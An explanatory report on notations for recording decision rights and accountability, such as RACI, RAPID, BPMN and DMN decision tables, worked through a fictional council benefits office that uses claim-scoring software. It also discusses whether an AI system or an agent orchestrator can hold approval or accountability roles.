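# Writing down who decides: formal notations for decision rights and accountability, and their use for decisions that involve AI

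## What is a decision right, and what must a record of one show?

A decision right is the recognised power to settle a given question on behalf of an organisation, such as whether to hire an applicant, what price to charge or whether to stop a payment. Organisations divide these powers among many people and commonly write down at least part of the division in job descriptions, spending limits, charts, tables of tasks or, for public bodies, statutes. Some of these documents are in ordinary prose, while others use a formal notation, which has fixed symbols, rules for combining them and a defined meaning, so that a program can check the document for gaps and contradictions.

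An AI system, meaning software built with machine learning that produces predictions, recommendations or actions, is hard to fit into such documents. The classic theories of decision rights largely predate such systems and, as *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out, do not explicitly consider an organisation in which an AI model is one of the decision-makers. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) locates authority in how machine outputs enter an organisation's decision procedures, so the same score can be advice in one office and the decision itself in another.

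### An invented benefits office

In this fictional example, a council benefits office uses software to score 10,000 benefit claims every month. A higher score means a stronger case for suspending payment, and the software recommends suspension for the 400 claims that score 0.8 or more. A caseworker decides on each recommendation, but a team manager must also approve any suspension that would stop £500 a month or more. The head of benefits answers for the service to the council's audit committee. An analytics unit sets the 0.8 threshold, a supplier retrains the model, and claimants can appeal.

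When a particular claimant's payments stop, the caseworker, the manager, the analytics unit, the supplier and the software could each plausibly be named as the one that decided.

### The right and the things that resemble it

A similar, older definition of a decision right comes from the economics of the firm. In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) defined it as the right to decide on an action and to take it. By power they meant that the party's decision "will be operative". A caseworker's decision to suspend a £300 payment is operative because it stops the money, but a decision to suspend a £700 payment has no effect until the manager approves it. Calling this a "right" does not imply moral approval. The holder usually cannot sell the right either. In Jensen and Meckling's example, a machine operator may run and maintain the machine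 but may not sell it and keep the proceeds.

Technical access is easy to mistake for a decision right because computer systems list it so neatly. Suppose the caseworker's account lets her press "suspend" on the £700 payment, although the right to make that decision belongs to a manager. The manager still has that right when an expired password locks them out of the system. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) considers what this distinction could mean for an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can act through tools or accounts. In its constructed case, a consumer-goods company sets up an agent to triage discount requests and configures it from the role permissions in the company's software. The agent follows documented policy and correctly blocks a new regional director, but it cannot recognise that the organisation actually relies for this decision on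 someone with no formal authority in the system. The case shows how the error could arise but does not measure how often it does.

Doing a task does not give a person or system the right to decide its outcome either. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that when several AI agents divide scientific work among themselves, role labels such as planner, critic or coder describe functions but may leave decision rights unspecified. A "critic" may find a fault in a plan for an experiment although nobody has decided whether the plan must then stop. Similarly, saying that the benefits software "scores claims" leaves open whether a caseworker may override its recommendation.

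Answering for the result is different again. The head of benefits may have looked at none of the 400 cases but must still explain the month's suspensions to the audit committee. A person or organisation is legally liable if a court can punish them or order them to pay. If a court orders the council to compensate a claimant, the council is liable, even though a caseworker made the decision and the head of benefits explained it. People use "responsibility" for all of these things and several others, so it is a poor word to base a record on.

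### Four steps, four answers

With those confusions out of the way, "who decides?" can still have more than one correct answer. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain how organisations survive when the people who take important decisions do not bear a major share of the financial consequences. They began by breaking the decision process into steps that different people can hold:

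- *initiation*, which produces proposals for using resources and structuring contracts;
- *ratification*, the choice of which proposals to carry out;
- *implementation*, the execution of the ratified choice;
- *monitoring*, which measures how the decision-makers performed and applies the rewards.

Fama and Jensen grouped initiating and implementing a decision as decision management, because the same people typically do both. They grouped ratifying and monitoring it as decision control. They hypothesised that the organisations that survive separate management from control, so that no individual has exclusive rights to both over the same decision.

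Here is how the steps fall in the benefits office.

| Step | Suspension under £500 a month | Suspension of £500 a month or more | The 0.8 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Software recommends | Software recommends, caseworker proposes | Analytics unit |
| Ratification | Caseworker | Team manager | Analytics unit |
| Implementation | Nobody named | Nobody named | Analytics unit |
| Monitoring | Audit committee, through the head of benefits | Audit committee, through the head of benefits | Nobody named |

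Somebody has to enter each suspension in the payment system, but the description of the office omits who does. With a good record, readers would see that gap immediately.

Setting the threshold, shown in the last column, is a decision right, though it is easy to overlook because it looks like a technical adjustment. By choosing 0.8, the analytics unit decides that 400 claims a month will reach a caseworker by this route and 9,600 will not. Lowering the figure to 0.7 would expose every claimant between the two scores to a possible suspension, without changing any caseworker's powers. The example mentions nobody else who proposes or approves the figure, so the unit holds both management and control of this decision, an arrangement Fama and Jensen expected large organisations to avoid. Retraining the model may also change which people are picked out, even if the threshold stays at 0.8, because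 a retrained model can give the same claim a different score. Someone must therefore hold the right to put a new version of the model into use, and the example does not specify whether that is the supplier or the council. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority, meaning effective control over what people decide, while managers keep the formal sign-off.

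Fama and Jensen analysed only private organisations that depend on voluntary contracting and exchange. Their explanation relies on residual claimants, such as shareholders, who bear the risk that income will fall short of what the organisation has promised to pay out. A council has no shareholders, so although the four steps still describe its decisions, the theory gives no grounds for predicting that a badly arranged benefits office will fail to survive.

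Jensen and Meckling's account of why organisations split decisions up is easier to apply. Some knowledge is hard to pass on. The caseworker may know that a claimant has just left hospital, and the analysts know how the model's errors vary with the score. Moving a right down the hierarchy towards the person with the relevant knowledge reduces the cost of poor information, but it raises the cost of inconsistent objectives, because the new holder may pursue her own aims. In Jensen and Meckling's model, the best place for the right is the level at which the saving on information just offsets the rise in the other cost. Organisations then need ways to mark out who holds which rights. They say job descriptions are often the best written evidence of this. Budgets divide rights by amount, much as the £500 limit does. Other rights develop informally through committees, projects and an organisation's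 internal "common law", so even a careful set of job descriptions will be incomplete.

### Accountability and its forum

An organisation that assigns a decision right must also keep the holder to the organisation's purposes, and accountability is one way to do so. The word is popular but imprecise. Writing about European governance in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it narrowly as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

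The forum is the person or body to whom the actor must give the account. It may be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. It need not be the party that gave the actor power, and a court that questions an official has usually delegated nothing to her. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose them. For instance, many audit offices can expose waste and recommend improvements but must leave it to parliament to put pressure on a minister.

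Bovens argued that transparency is not enough for accountability, because information can be public without any particular forum examining it. The council is transparent if it publishes its monthly count of suspensions on a website, but accountability in his sense requires that the audit committee can question the head of benefits about the count and judge the answer, and that this judgement can have consequences.

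The political scientist Staffan Lindberg thought that this formulation reinvented the wheel. Lindberg (2013), in *Mapping accountability*, went back through the older literature and drew out five conditions:

1. there is an agent or institution that has to give an account;
2. there is an area or domain that the account covers;
3. there is a principal, the party to whom the agent gives the account;
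4. the principal has a right to require the agent to inform, and to explain or justify decisions in that domain;
5. the principal has a right to sanction the agent for failing to do so.

The fifth condition covers only a refusal to explain. The principal may or may not also have the power to punish a bad decision that the agent has explained properly. The second condition is useful to anyone writing a record because they must establish whether the domain of the head of benefits includes the threshold, which a different unit sets. The phrase "accountable for benefits" leaves this unclear. Lindberg also held that an actor can be accountable only if they have some discretion and are not merely carrying out another's will. If the head of benefits has no say over the 0.8 threshold, the committee may be questioning the wrong person.

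The difference between Lindberg's and Bovens's accounts that matters most for designing a record is whether the actor must report unasked. In the time-line in Lindberg's *Accountability* (2009), the principal transfers power, the agent acts, and the principal requests information only afterwards. The agent complies or refuses, and the principal decides whether to apply a sanction. Bovens expected the actor to feel obliged to come forward. *Designing Accountable Systems*, by the computer scientists Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), contrasts regular updates to the forum with an account on demand. This goes slightly further than Bovens, who wrote that public officials *often* have a formal duty to report regularly and allowed for informal duties too. The contrast is still useful. If the analytics unit lowers the threshold to 0.7 in March, a committee that receives a monthly report listing the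 threshold will see the change, but one that can demand any document will probably not ask about a threshold it has never heard of. So a record should state who owes an account to whom, and whether it is due on a schedule or on request.

### How formal a record can be

The least formal way to record such an arrangement is a drawing. A manager sketches a box for the software, a box for the caseworker and an arrow between them. The arrow might mean "sends recommendations to", "comes before" or "reports to", and readers will assume the meaning they expect.

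A fixed syntax limits how people can write down a decision right. For example, an organisation might adopt a table of tasks against roles and allow only certain letters in the cells. A program can then reject an unknown letter or an empty row. It cannot check whether two departments mean the same thing by the letter for "approves", because the notation does not define what approval permits or requires, so a well-formed table can still mislead readers.

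The most formal records use a language with a defined meaning, so that a program can work out what follows from a text. Let *a* be the amount in pounds that a suspension would stop each month. The ratification rule of the benefits office is then:

- if *a* < 500, the caseworker's decision is final;
- if *a* ≥ 500, the suspension needs the team manager's approval.

Every amount falls under exactly one line, and a program can confirm this. If an older staff manual lets caseworkers decide alone "up to and including £500", and someone writes both rules in the same formal language, a checker will report a conflict at exactly £500, which a human reader could miss for years. The council could also have its payment system enforce the rule by refusing any £650 suspension that lacks a manager's approval. Technical access would then match the decision right on this point, as long as someone kept the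 rule up to date.

Kacianka and Pretschner give accountability relations a defined meaning in a different way, by drawing them as structural causal models. In these diagrams, an arrow stands for a causal influence, and a missing arrow is a claim that there is none. If no path leads from a person's actions to an outcome, that person cannot be accountable for the outcome under the model. Kacianka and Pretschner acknowledge that no automatic procedure turns a definition of accountability into such a diagram, and that the diagram expresses its author's understanding. This precision makes errors easier to find, but the author can still draw the wrong arrows.

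### Legible, evaluable, auditable

Formality alone is therefore a poor measure of a record, so this report compares notations using three simpler tests. A record is *legible* if a reader can see from it who decides, *evaluable* if a reader can judge from it whether the arrangement works, and *auditable* if an outsider can compare it with evidence of what happened.

The first two tests follow Bovens's distinction between mapping an agency's accountability relations and assessing whether they are adequate. Lindberg's work supports the second and third tests. He argued that accountability needs standards, since nobody can judge conduct without an idea of what is acceptable, and that it needs some evidence of how the agent behaved.

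The sentence "A caseworker decides on each recommendation" is legible but hardly evaluable, because it sets no standard for what the caseworker must consider, how much time she should have, or how many successful appeals the council would regard as too many. Whether it is auditable depends on what records the office keeps. An outsider would want an entry for each of the 400 recommendations with the score, the model version, the caseworker's name, her decision and, for the larger sums, the manager's approval. The outsider could then check for suspensions of £500 or more that no manager approved.

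Conversely, a rule in program code may be easy to compare with a log but impossible for a claimant to read. A record can also pass all three tests for one question and omit another entirely. If the council documents its caseworkers' decisions carefully but doesn't record who set the threshold, an auditor can confirm that staff dealt with all 400 recommendations but can't learn who decided that the other 9,600 claims would go no further.

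## What does a responsibility matrix record, and what does it leave out?

A responsibility matrix is a table with a row for each task or decision and a column for each role. A letter in a cell shows how that role takes part. The best-known version is RACI, whose letters stand for Responsible, Accountable, Consulted and Informed.

### From linear charts to RACI

The format is older than the name. Gilmore and Nelson, in *Responsibility Charting in Corrections*, trace it to a 1954 article by Alfred Larke, who offered the "linear responsibility chart" to business readers as a new tool for executives. Robert Melcher developed parts of the procedure for drawing one up in 1967, and management books of 1973 and 1977 described it further. Gilmore was a researcher at the Wharton School and Nelson was deputy director of the Michigan Department of Corrections. They wrote in 1977 or later, and they already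 used the four letters:

- R, *responsible*, takes the initiative, develops the alternatives and perhaps makes a first recommendation;
- A, *approve*, signs off or vetoes the decision, or chooses among the alternatives;
- C, *consult*, gives a view beforehand but has no veto;
- I, *informed*, hears about the decision afterwards.

The meanings of C and I have barely changed since, but those of R and A have. Smith and Erwin, in *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, define R as the "doer" who completes the task, and A as the person who is ultimately answerable for it and has the authority to say yes or no. In terms of Fama and Jensen's four steps, R has moved from initiation to implementation, while A now includes answering for the result as well as ratification. Some organisations mix the two versions. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) labels A "accountable" but describes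 an approver, and its R still makes the initial recommendation. Two organisations can therefore fill in identical tables and mean different things by them.

The letter A, as now used, combines a decision right with accountability. Smith and Erwin want the same person to hold both, and one letter is enough when that happens. In the benefits office, the team manager approves a £700 suspension, but the head of benefits answers for it to the audit committee.

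### DACI and RAPID

Two variants name the decision roles more directly. DACI has a Driver who steers the decision to completion, an Approver who makes it, Contributors who advise and people who are Informed. RAPID, from the consultancy Bain, stands for Recommend, Agree, Perform, Input and Decide. Rogers and Blenko (2006) argued in *Who Has the D?* that clear decision roles help a company act sooner, because it knows where its bottlenecks are and who can resolve them.

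| Part in the decision | Early charts | Modern RACI | DACI | RAPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes or drives | R | No separate letter | D | R |
| Decides | A | A | A | D |
| Can block but not adopt | No separate letter | No separate letter | No separate letter | A |
| Gives input beforehand | C | C | C | I |
| Carries it out | No separate letter | R | No separate letter | P |
| Hears afterwards | I | I | I | No separate letter |

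The same letter can mean opposite things. An I gives input before the decision in RAPID but only hears about it afterwards in RACI.

RAPID suits the benefits office better in one respect, because it separates recommending a decision from carrying it out. For a £700 suspension, the caseworker recommends and the manager decides, but the office has never settled who enters the suspension in the payment system, so nobody can be given the P. In RACI the caseworker would get the R, and a reader might assume that she enters the suspension too. Ashridge on Operating Models' *Decision Grids* (2017) counts RAPID's single decider among its strengths, but points out that both RAPID and RACI leave out the managers and governance bodies above the decider, who can typically overrule the decision.

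### The rules and what a check can find

A matrix is simple to state formally. Let *T* be the set of tasks and *P* the set of roles. The matrix *M* gives each pair of a task *t* and a role *p* a set of letters, so that *M*(*t*, *p*) ⊆ {R, A, C, I}. The empty set is a blank cell, and {A, R} is the common entry "A/R", for a role that both does the task and is accountable for it. The usual rules are that, for every task *t*:

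- exactly one role *p* has A in *M*(*t*, *p*);
- at least one role *p* has R in *M*(*t*, *p*).

Smith and Erwin call the rule about A the first rule of RACI charting. Gilmore and Nelson only warn that having many approvers makes it easy to shift blame. Practice on R also varies. The University of California, San Francisco's guide, *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, requires an R on every row but discourages more than one.

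A program can check both rules by counting the letters in each row. Counting the As finds tasks with no owner or with two. The program can also count the As in each column to find a role with too many, but this is a warning rather than an error because the organisation has to choose the limit.

The benefits office's matrix uses Smith and Erwin's definitions. The head of benefits gets an I (Informed) for suspensions because she has to explain them later. The letters assigned to the software in the matrix are provisional.

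| Task | Software | Caseworker | Team manager | Head of benefits | Analytics unit | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the month's claims | R | | | A | | |
| Suspend a payment under £500 a month | C | A/R | | I | | |
| Suspend a payment of £500 a month or more | C | R | A | I | | |
| Set the score threshold | | | | | A/R | |
| Retrain the model and approve the new version | | | | | | R |
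| Stop the system | | | | | | |

The check shows that retraining has no A and that stopping the system has neither an A nor an R. If a faulty update gave every claim a score above 0.8, nobody would know whose job it was to switch the software off.

Suppose a colleague repairs the table by giving the head of benefits an A in every row, because she answers for the whole service. The rows for the two kinds of suspension and the threshold now have two As each. Deleting the older As leaves one per row, but the head of benefits then holds all six, and the table no longer shows that the team manager can approve large suspensions. Once someone adds an R for stopping the system, the matrix satisfies both row rules but describes the office less accurately than the first draft did.

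Counting letters also cannot reveal a missing row. The table omits appeals and the entry of suspensions in the payment system, yet no cell looks wrong. Smith and Erwin list omitted actions as a common fault in these charts. They suggest 10 to 25 activities per process, so by their standard the council has defined this process too narrowly.

### What the cells cannot hold

The table needs two rows for suspensions because a letter cannot depend on an amount. Every further condition multiplies the rows. If the council also had different rules for claimants with children and for new claims, the three yes-or-no conditions could produce eight rows for what staff regard as one decision. The program that counts the letters cannot confirm that the eight row labels cover every case, because it does not interpret them.

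The letters indicate little about the order of events. C comes before the decision and I comes after it, but the table does not show that the software scores a claim before the caseworker sees it, or how long the manager has to reply. Smith and Erwin recommend adding a process map for that kind of detail.

Vetoes are also hard to record. If the council's data protection officer may block a retrained model but not order its release, a C is too weak for her, and a second A breaks the rule allowing only one. The matrix also doesn't help when people disagree. If the head of benefits thinks the 0.8 threshold is too low, the A shows that the analytics unit can keep it, but no letter shows where she could take her objection.

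When the team manager goes on leave, someone else must approve the large suspensions. Smith and Erwin advise listing roles instead of personal names, so that the chart still applies when staff change. But listing roles does not establish whether the manager may delegate her approval to a deputy, for how long, or who answers for the deputy's mistakes.

Roles also change. Smith and Erwin expect "drift" and advise revisiting the chart periodically, while Gilmore and Nelson compare a finished chart to a contract for a specified period. If the council overwrites its table, an auditor in October can't tell who owned the threshold in March. Keeping dated versions would solve this with little effort.

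The forum is a more serious omission from a record of accountability. The A marks someone as answerable, but the table does not show that they answer to the audit committee. The council would do better to add a column headed "Answers to" than to give the committee an I, because Smith and Erwin define I as one-way communication and a forum must be able to ask questions.

### Does drawing one up reduce confusion?

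In October 1976, Michigan's corrections department divided its field services into three regions. Problems arose over the new division of authority, so the department tried responsibility charting. Officials listed 35 recurring decisions. Three regional administrators, three deputies, ten area managers, three business managers and some central office staff then voted individually on what role they thought the reorganization plan gave each unit in each decision.

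Their answers differed widely. On leases, nine people gave the regional administrator an A and seven gave a C. Ten thought the central office had to approve leases, although the reorganisation was meant to move such decisions away from that office. After discussion, the group gave the A to the regional administrator and the R to the area manager, and gave the central office no role. Gilmore and Nelson report that the group reached consensus in every case without needing a ruling from the deputy director.

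This is good evidence that charting can reveal hidden disagreement, but weak evidence that it improves decisions, because the department had no comparison group and the article gives no count of later errors. One of the article's two authors was a senior official of the department.

The nearest thing to a proper trial of responsibility matrices tested conversations about roles instead. In *A Field Experiment Testing Supervisory Role Clarification*, Schaubroeck, Ganster and colleagues (1993) randomly assigned workers in the business services division of a large university either to a thorough discussion of their roles with a supervisor or to a waiting list. The discussions appeared to reduce role ambiguity and dissatisfaction with supervisors, but had no effect on other kinds of subjective strain, physical symptoms or time lost to illness. Conflict between roles fell in both groups, so that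 drop can't be attributed to the discussions.

The evidence that a responsibility matrix reduces error is thin, and surveys add little to it. *Role Clarity and Organizational Level* (1978) covered 490 underwriting staff in 20 insurance offices and found that people with clearer roles also rated their organisations as more effective, though the relationship was not significant at the higher levels. This correlation cannot show that clarity caused the higher ratings, and staff may have clear roles without a matrix. Jackson and Schuler, in *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity and Role Conflict*, found many discrepancies among the reported results in this field. Kacianka and Pretschner consider tools like RACI important in practice but say they do not rest on a sophisticated scientific literature. None of these studies directly tested whether a matrix reduces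 error.

### Which letters can an AI system hold?

Under a common rule of thumb, an AI system can be responsible (R), consulted (C) or informed (I), but never accountable (A). A course template from Temple University suggests the same rule. It gives an "AI Agent" its own column beside the IT staff and the provost and leaves the cells for the user to fill in, but it defines A as a "single individual" who ultimately owns the outcome.

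The permitted letters do not fully fit the benefits software. C requires two-way communication, but the software only sends a score, so the caseworker cannot tell it that the claimant has just left hospital. R fits the scoring of claims if it means "doer". But Gilmore and Nelson held that the R role is accountable for failing to act and for bad recommendations that others follow. Under their definition, giving the software an R for suspensions would make it answerable for the cases it failed to pick out, which the ban on A was presumably meant to prevent.

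Neam's *Chapter 21 — RACI* describes the opposite arrangement. In Neam, a framework for building teams of AI agents, the orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks to the other agents, holds the A for every task. It selects exactly one agent as R, collects input from the Cs, checks the finished work against set criteria and notifies the Is. If the work fails, the orchestrator can retry the task, reassign it or, after a maximum number of attempts, escalate it to a human. The system logs each assignment with its times and test results. According to Neam's documentation, the orchestrator always holds the A because only it has the full context of the project.

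That is a reason to let the orchestrator coordinate and approve work, but it does not make the orchestrator accountable in Bovens's sense. Bovens's definition of an actor covers organisations as well as people, so being a program does not by itself rule the orchestrator out. The orchestrator also has some discretion, which Lindberg required, and its log provides part of an account. But Neam lacks a forum, because the human reviewer receives a task that the agents could not finish, and the documentation gives nobody the job of judging how the orchestrator used its powers.

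The chapter illustrates the difference with an invented incident. After someone renames a data column, a model that predicts customer departures stops returning valid results for 12% of customers. The engineer on call can query the log, which lists the orchestrator as the approver of the deployment and the renaming as handled. She now knows which program approved the faulty system, but a person still has to explain why that program's checks were inadequate.

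Neam's developers also report that removing the RACI component lowered their traceability score from 1.00 to 0.20 over five runs but did not change the model's predictive accuracy. The component writes the records of who did and approved what, so removing it was almost certain to lower the score. The experiment shows that the logs are useful for tracing work, but it did not test whether a program can be accountable.

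A developer could supply the missing forum by appointing someone to question the orchestrator's approvals and withdraw its powers. The remaining dispute would be whether the orchestrator can face consequences. Kacianka and Pretschner summarise a psychological account by Hall and colleagues, in which people feel accountable because they expect that others may evaluate them and reward or sanction them. If accountability depends on that expectation, switching off a program that lacks it is a repair by its operators. But switching it off could count as a consequence if accountability requires only that the forum can change what the actor may do next.

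Much of the disagreement over A disappears once its two meanings are separated. In early charts it meant *approve*, and Neam's orchestrator can hold that role because its approval takes effect. A now means *accountable*, a definition the orchestrator does not meet, so an organisation that uses the orchestrator should name a person or body to answer for its approvals.

The ban on A has a different weakness in that it applies only to the rows somebody has thought to write. The software in effect makes the decision to leave alone the claims that score below 0.8. If the council added a row for that decision, the ban would require a human owner for it. The analytics unit is the obvious candidate because it chose the threshold. It could explain why it chose 0.8, but not why a particular claim scored 0.3 unless it could examine the supplier's model.

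## How do process diagrams and decision tables show who decides?

A responsibility matrix does not show the order of events, and it needs an extra row for every condition, such as the £500 limit. Two standards from the Object Management Group (OMG), a technology standards consortium, address these problems. Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) describes the order of work, and Decision Model and Notation (DMN) describes the logic of the decisions within it.

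### Tasks, gateways and lanes

A BPMN diagram is a flow chart with a fixed set of symbols. Rounded boxes are tasks, circles are events such as the start of the month, and arrows show their order. Diamonds are gateways, where the flow splits or joins. An exclusive gateway sends a case down one branch, while a parallel gateway sends it down all of them. A rectangle called a pool encloses the work of one participant, such as the council, and strips called lanes divide the pool. If a diagram is detailed enough, a program called a process engine can run it, passing each task to a person or a piece of software when its turn comes.

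In the benefits office, a claim would take this path:

1. In the software's lane, a task scores the claim.
2. A gateway ends the process for scores below 0.8 and sends the rest to the caseworker's lane.
3. The caseworker reviews the recommendation, and the process ends if she rejects it.
4. A gateway sends suspensions of £500 a month or more to the team manager's lane for approval. Smaller ones skip this step.
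5. A task enters the suspension in the payment system.

The diagram makes the order of the steps clear. The modeller also has to put step 5 in somebody's lane, so the office must decide who does it, a question its matrix left out.

The diamond in step 2 is a gateway. It only routes a claim according to a result that already exists, although it looks like a decision. The analytics unit chose the value 0.8 outside this process, so the unit has no lane and a reader would not learn of its role. The diagram also omits the head of benefits and the audit committee because they perform none of the tasks.

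Software AG's *Lanes*, a manual page for the company's modelling software, states that lanes have no defined meaning in BPMN. They usually represent parts of an organisation but can stand for any categorisation, so the council could label them "urgent" and "routine" and still have a valid diagram. By convention, a lane shows who performs a step, but it doesn't show who is accountable for the result.

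### Turning RACI letters into tasks

*Automated Resource Assignment in BPMN Models Using RACI Matrices* (Cabanillas, Resinas and Ruiz-Cortés, 2012) describes a program that combines a plain BPMN diagram with a RACI matrix to put the missing roles into a process that an engine can run. The program replaces each activity with a sub-process, a box that opens to show smaller steps, so the outer diagram looks almost unchanged. The matrix has a fifth letter, S for Support, for someone who helps with the work.

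| Letter | What the sub-process contains |
|---|---|
| R | This person performs the task |
| A | This person approves the finished work or sends it back |
| S | This person helps if R asks, and R assesses the help |
| C | This person gives information if R asks, and R considers it |
| I | This person receives a message after the approval |

An engine also needs to know which team manager should approve a suspension. The researchers therefore let users add restrictions to each letter, in a small language called RAL. For a £700 suspension, the council could write:

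`(HAS ROLE TeamManager) AND (NOT (IS PERSON WHO DID ACTIVITY ReviewRecommendation))`

This prevents a manager who is covering for an absent caseworker from approving her own proposal.

RAL has a formal meaning, so a program can analyse the assignments before anyone runs the process. It can list every activity in which a given person may take part, or report whether one person could end up responsible for all of them. It can also check consistency, meaning that every activity will always have someone eligible to do it. If the office has only one team manager and she reviews a claim herself, the rule above leaves nobody to approve the suspension, and the check would reveal this. In *Specification and automated design-time analysis of the business process human resource perspective*, Cabanillas Macias, Resinas and colleagues (2015) noted that researchers had proposed many checks on the order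 of tasks, such as finding deadlocks, but few on the people who perform them. A thesis summary, *Enhancing the management of resource-aware business processes*, reports that a project with a multinational organisation showed that the analysis could check conformance with business rules.

The translation would misrepresent how the council handles suspensions. Its matrix gives the software a C for them, which would become a step in which the caseworker decides whether to consult the software. In practice, she receives the recommendation without asking for it, and it is the reason she is looking at the claim.

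The row for scoring claims causes a worse problem. Let R(*t*) be the set of roles with an R for activity *t*, and likewise for the other letters. Cabanillas and colleagues impose two rules:

- if R(*t*) is empty, then A(*t*), S(*t*) and C(*t*) must be empty too;
- if R(*t*) is not empty, then A(*t*) must not be empty.

In their scheme R belongs to a person, so a task that a system executes automatically has no R and therefore cannot have an A. It may keep only an I. The council would have to delete the head of benefits' A for scoring. Deleting the A would be harmless for a task that sends a reminder email, but it would leave no one accountable for the step that picks out 400 claimants. The council could work around the rule by adding a human task, such as "release this month's scores", and assigning the R and the A to that task.

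*A template-based approach for responsibility management in executable business processes* (Cabanillas, Resinas and Ruiz-Cortés, 2017) later made the researchers' method more flexible by letting each organisation choose from a library of sub-processes. An accountable person might approve the finished work, receive an alert when it is late, or both. The program checks that the matrix fits the chosen template, which may require exactly one R and at most one A. But the matrix still covers only activities that the organisation cannot automate.

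The 2017 work also exposed an ambiguity in ordinary matrices. Suppose the council gives both its lawyers and its data protection staff a C for approving a retrained model. Cabanillas and colleagues identify three possible meanings: consult one person from either role, one person who holds both roles, or one person from each role. A human reader would probably assume the last, but someone must choose a meaning before an engine can apply the rule.

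By default, BPMN defines only the R, which it confusingly calls the "potential owner" of a task. Cabanillas and colleagues reviewed commercial tools and found that Signavio, Bizagi and ARIS let users record the other letters but treated them as documentation when the process ran. Their own translation puts the A into effect, but as approval or supervision. None of the steps it generates requires the accountable person to explain a decision to a forum.

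### What a decision requires, and who owns it

OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (DMN) starts from the decision instead of the flow of work. Version 1.5 of the standard (2024), since superseded, is meant for business staff as well as programmers. It treats a decision as using some logic to determine an output value from input values, whether a person or a program does it.

The upper level of a DMN model is a decision requirements diagram, with four main elements:

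- *decisions*, such as how to route a claim;
- *input data*, such as the monthly amount;
- *business knowledge models*, which hold reusable logic such as a set of rules or a predictive model;
- *knowledge sources*, which stand for the authority behind the logic, such as a manager, a policy booklet or a statute.

Three kinds of arrow show the information, logic and authority that each decision needs. No decision may require itself, even indirectly, so a program can detect circular reasoning. In the benefits office, "route the claim" would require the monthly amount and the output of "score the claim", which would use the supplier's model. The threshold policy would appear as a knowledge source with the analytics unit as its owner, so this diagram would show the unit that was missing from the process diagram.

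However, according to OMG's specification, knowledge sources and the arrows from them have no execution semantics (they do nothing when a program runs the model), and "their interpretation is necessarily vague". An arrow from the analytics unit could mean that the unit wrote the rule or that it manages the decision.

The specification also gives every decision two optional fields, `decisionMaker` and `decisionOwner`, for the organisational units that make the decision and those that own it. These fields seem to separate deciding from answering for the decision, which RACI's single A does not do, but the specification does not define what owning a decision involves. Either field can contain any number of units, including none, so a valid model can give a decision two owners or none. The class for organisational units is a placeholder until OMG adopts a fuller definition from another standard.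 Tools must let users see these fields, although the diagram would not normally display them.

The maker and owner fields do not affect execution, although the specification is explicit about this only for knowledge sources. It lists the two fields under "business context", apart from the logical components of a decision, and running a model means evaluating its logic on input data. If the council changed the owner from the analytics unit to the head of benefits, every claim would get the same result.

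### A table with a hole in it

The lower level of DMN contains the logic itself, often as a decision table. Each row is a rule, and a dash means the rule accepts any value. Here is a table for routing claims, with one deliberate error.

| Row | Score | Monthly amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | < 0.8 | – | Payment continues |
| 2 | ≥ 0.8 | < £500 | Caseworker decides |
| 3 | > 0.8 | ≥ £500 | Caseworker proposes, manager must approve |

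To check the table, let *s* be the score, from 0 to 1, and *a* the monthly amount, from £0 upwards. Each row *i* covers a region *Cᵢ* of the possible pairs (*s*, *a*). The table is complete if the regions together cover every pair, and it has no overlaps if *Cᵢ* ∩ *Cⱼ* = ∅ whenever *i* ≠ *j*. A program can check both properties by splitting each input at the values used in the rules, testing one case from each of the nine resulting combinations, and counting the rows that match.

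| | Under £500 | Exactly £500 | Over £500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score exactly 0.8 | 1 | **0** | **0** |
| Score above 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The zeros show that the table gives no outcome for a £700 claim that scores exactly 0.8, because the ">" in row 3 should be "≥". Such claims might be rarer than one in a thousand if the software reports many decimal places. If it rounds to two, every score from 0.795 to just under 0.805 becomes 0.80, and a claim will fall into the gap sooner.

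Changing row 1 to "≤ 0.8" instead would give each unmatched claim one matching row, but it would create a new fault because a £300 claim with a score of exactly 0.8 would match both row 1 and row 2.

The outcome for that claim depends on the table's hit policy, a setting that determines the result when several rows match. Under *Unique*, the default, overlaps are errors. *Any* permits them if the matching rows give the same outcome. *Priority* picks the outcome that ranks highest in a separate list, *First* takes the earliest matching row, and *Collect* returns all the matches. Under *First*, row 1 would apply to the £300 claim and the payment would continue. If a colleague later moved row 1 to the bottom to make the table easier to read, the same claim would go to a caseworker, so the new row order would change who decides.

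For full automation, OMG requires logic that gives a result for every possible set of inputs. The benefits office has only partial automation, for which the specification allows modellers to write out the automated routing in full but leave the human reviewer's decision unspecified. The corrected table would therefore be complete even though it doesn't state when a caseworker should reject a recommendation. The check also doesn't test whether 0.8 is a good threshold, since a table with 0.7 would pass too.

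A program can also check across both notations that earlier tasks in the BPMN process supply every input the decision needs. This check would catch a process that looked up the monthly amount only after routing the claim.

### When the input is a learned score

A DMN decision can call any analytic model that works as a function, including a machine learning model, and the specification has a pattern for logic that comes from predictive analytics. Someone reading the decision table, though, sees the model only as a single column headed "Score".

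Let *x* be everything the software uses about a claim, and let *f* be the model that turns it into a score. The table is a second function, *g*, and the outcome is *g*(*f*(*x*), *a*). The nine tests above cover *g* completely but do not test *f*. If a retrained model still recommends 400 suspensions but replaces 150 of the claimants with other people, the table passes the same tests and the monthly total does not change.

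In an ordinary eligibility table, a claimant could find the row used for her case and dispute that it applied, perhaps because the council had recorded her savings wrongly. In this table she would find only that her score was at least 0.8. The judgement about which facts make a suspension reasonable, which she might want to contest, is inside *f*, and the table would look the same if *f* were a poor model.

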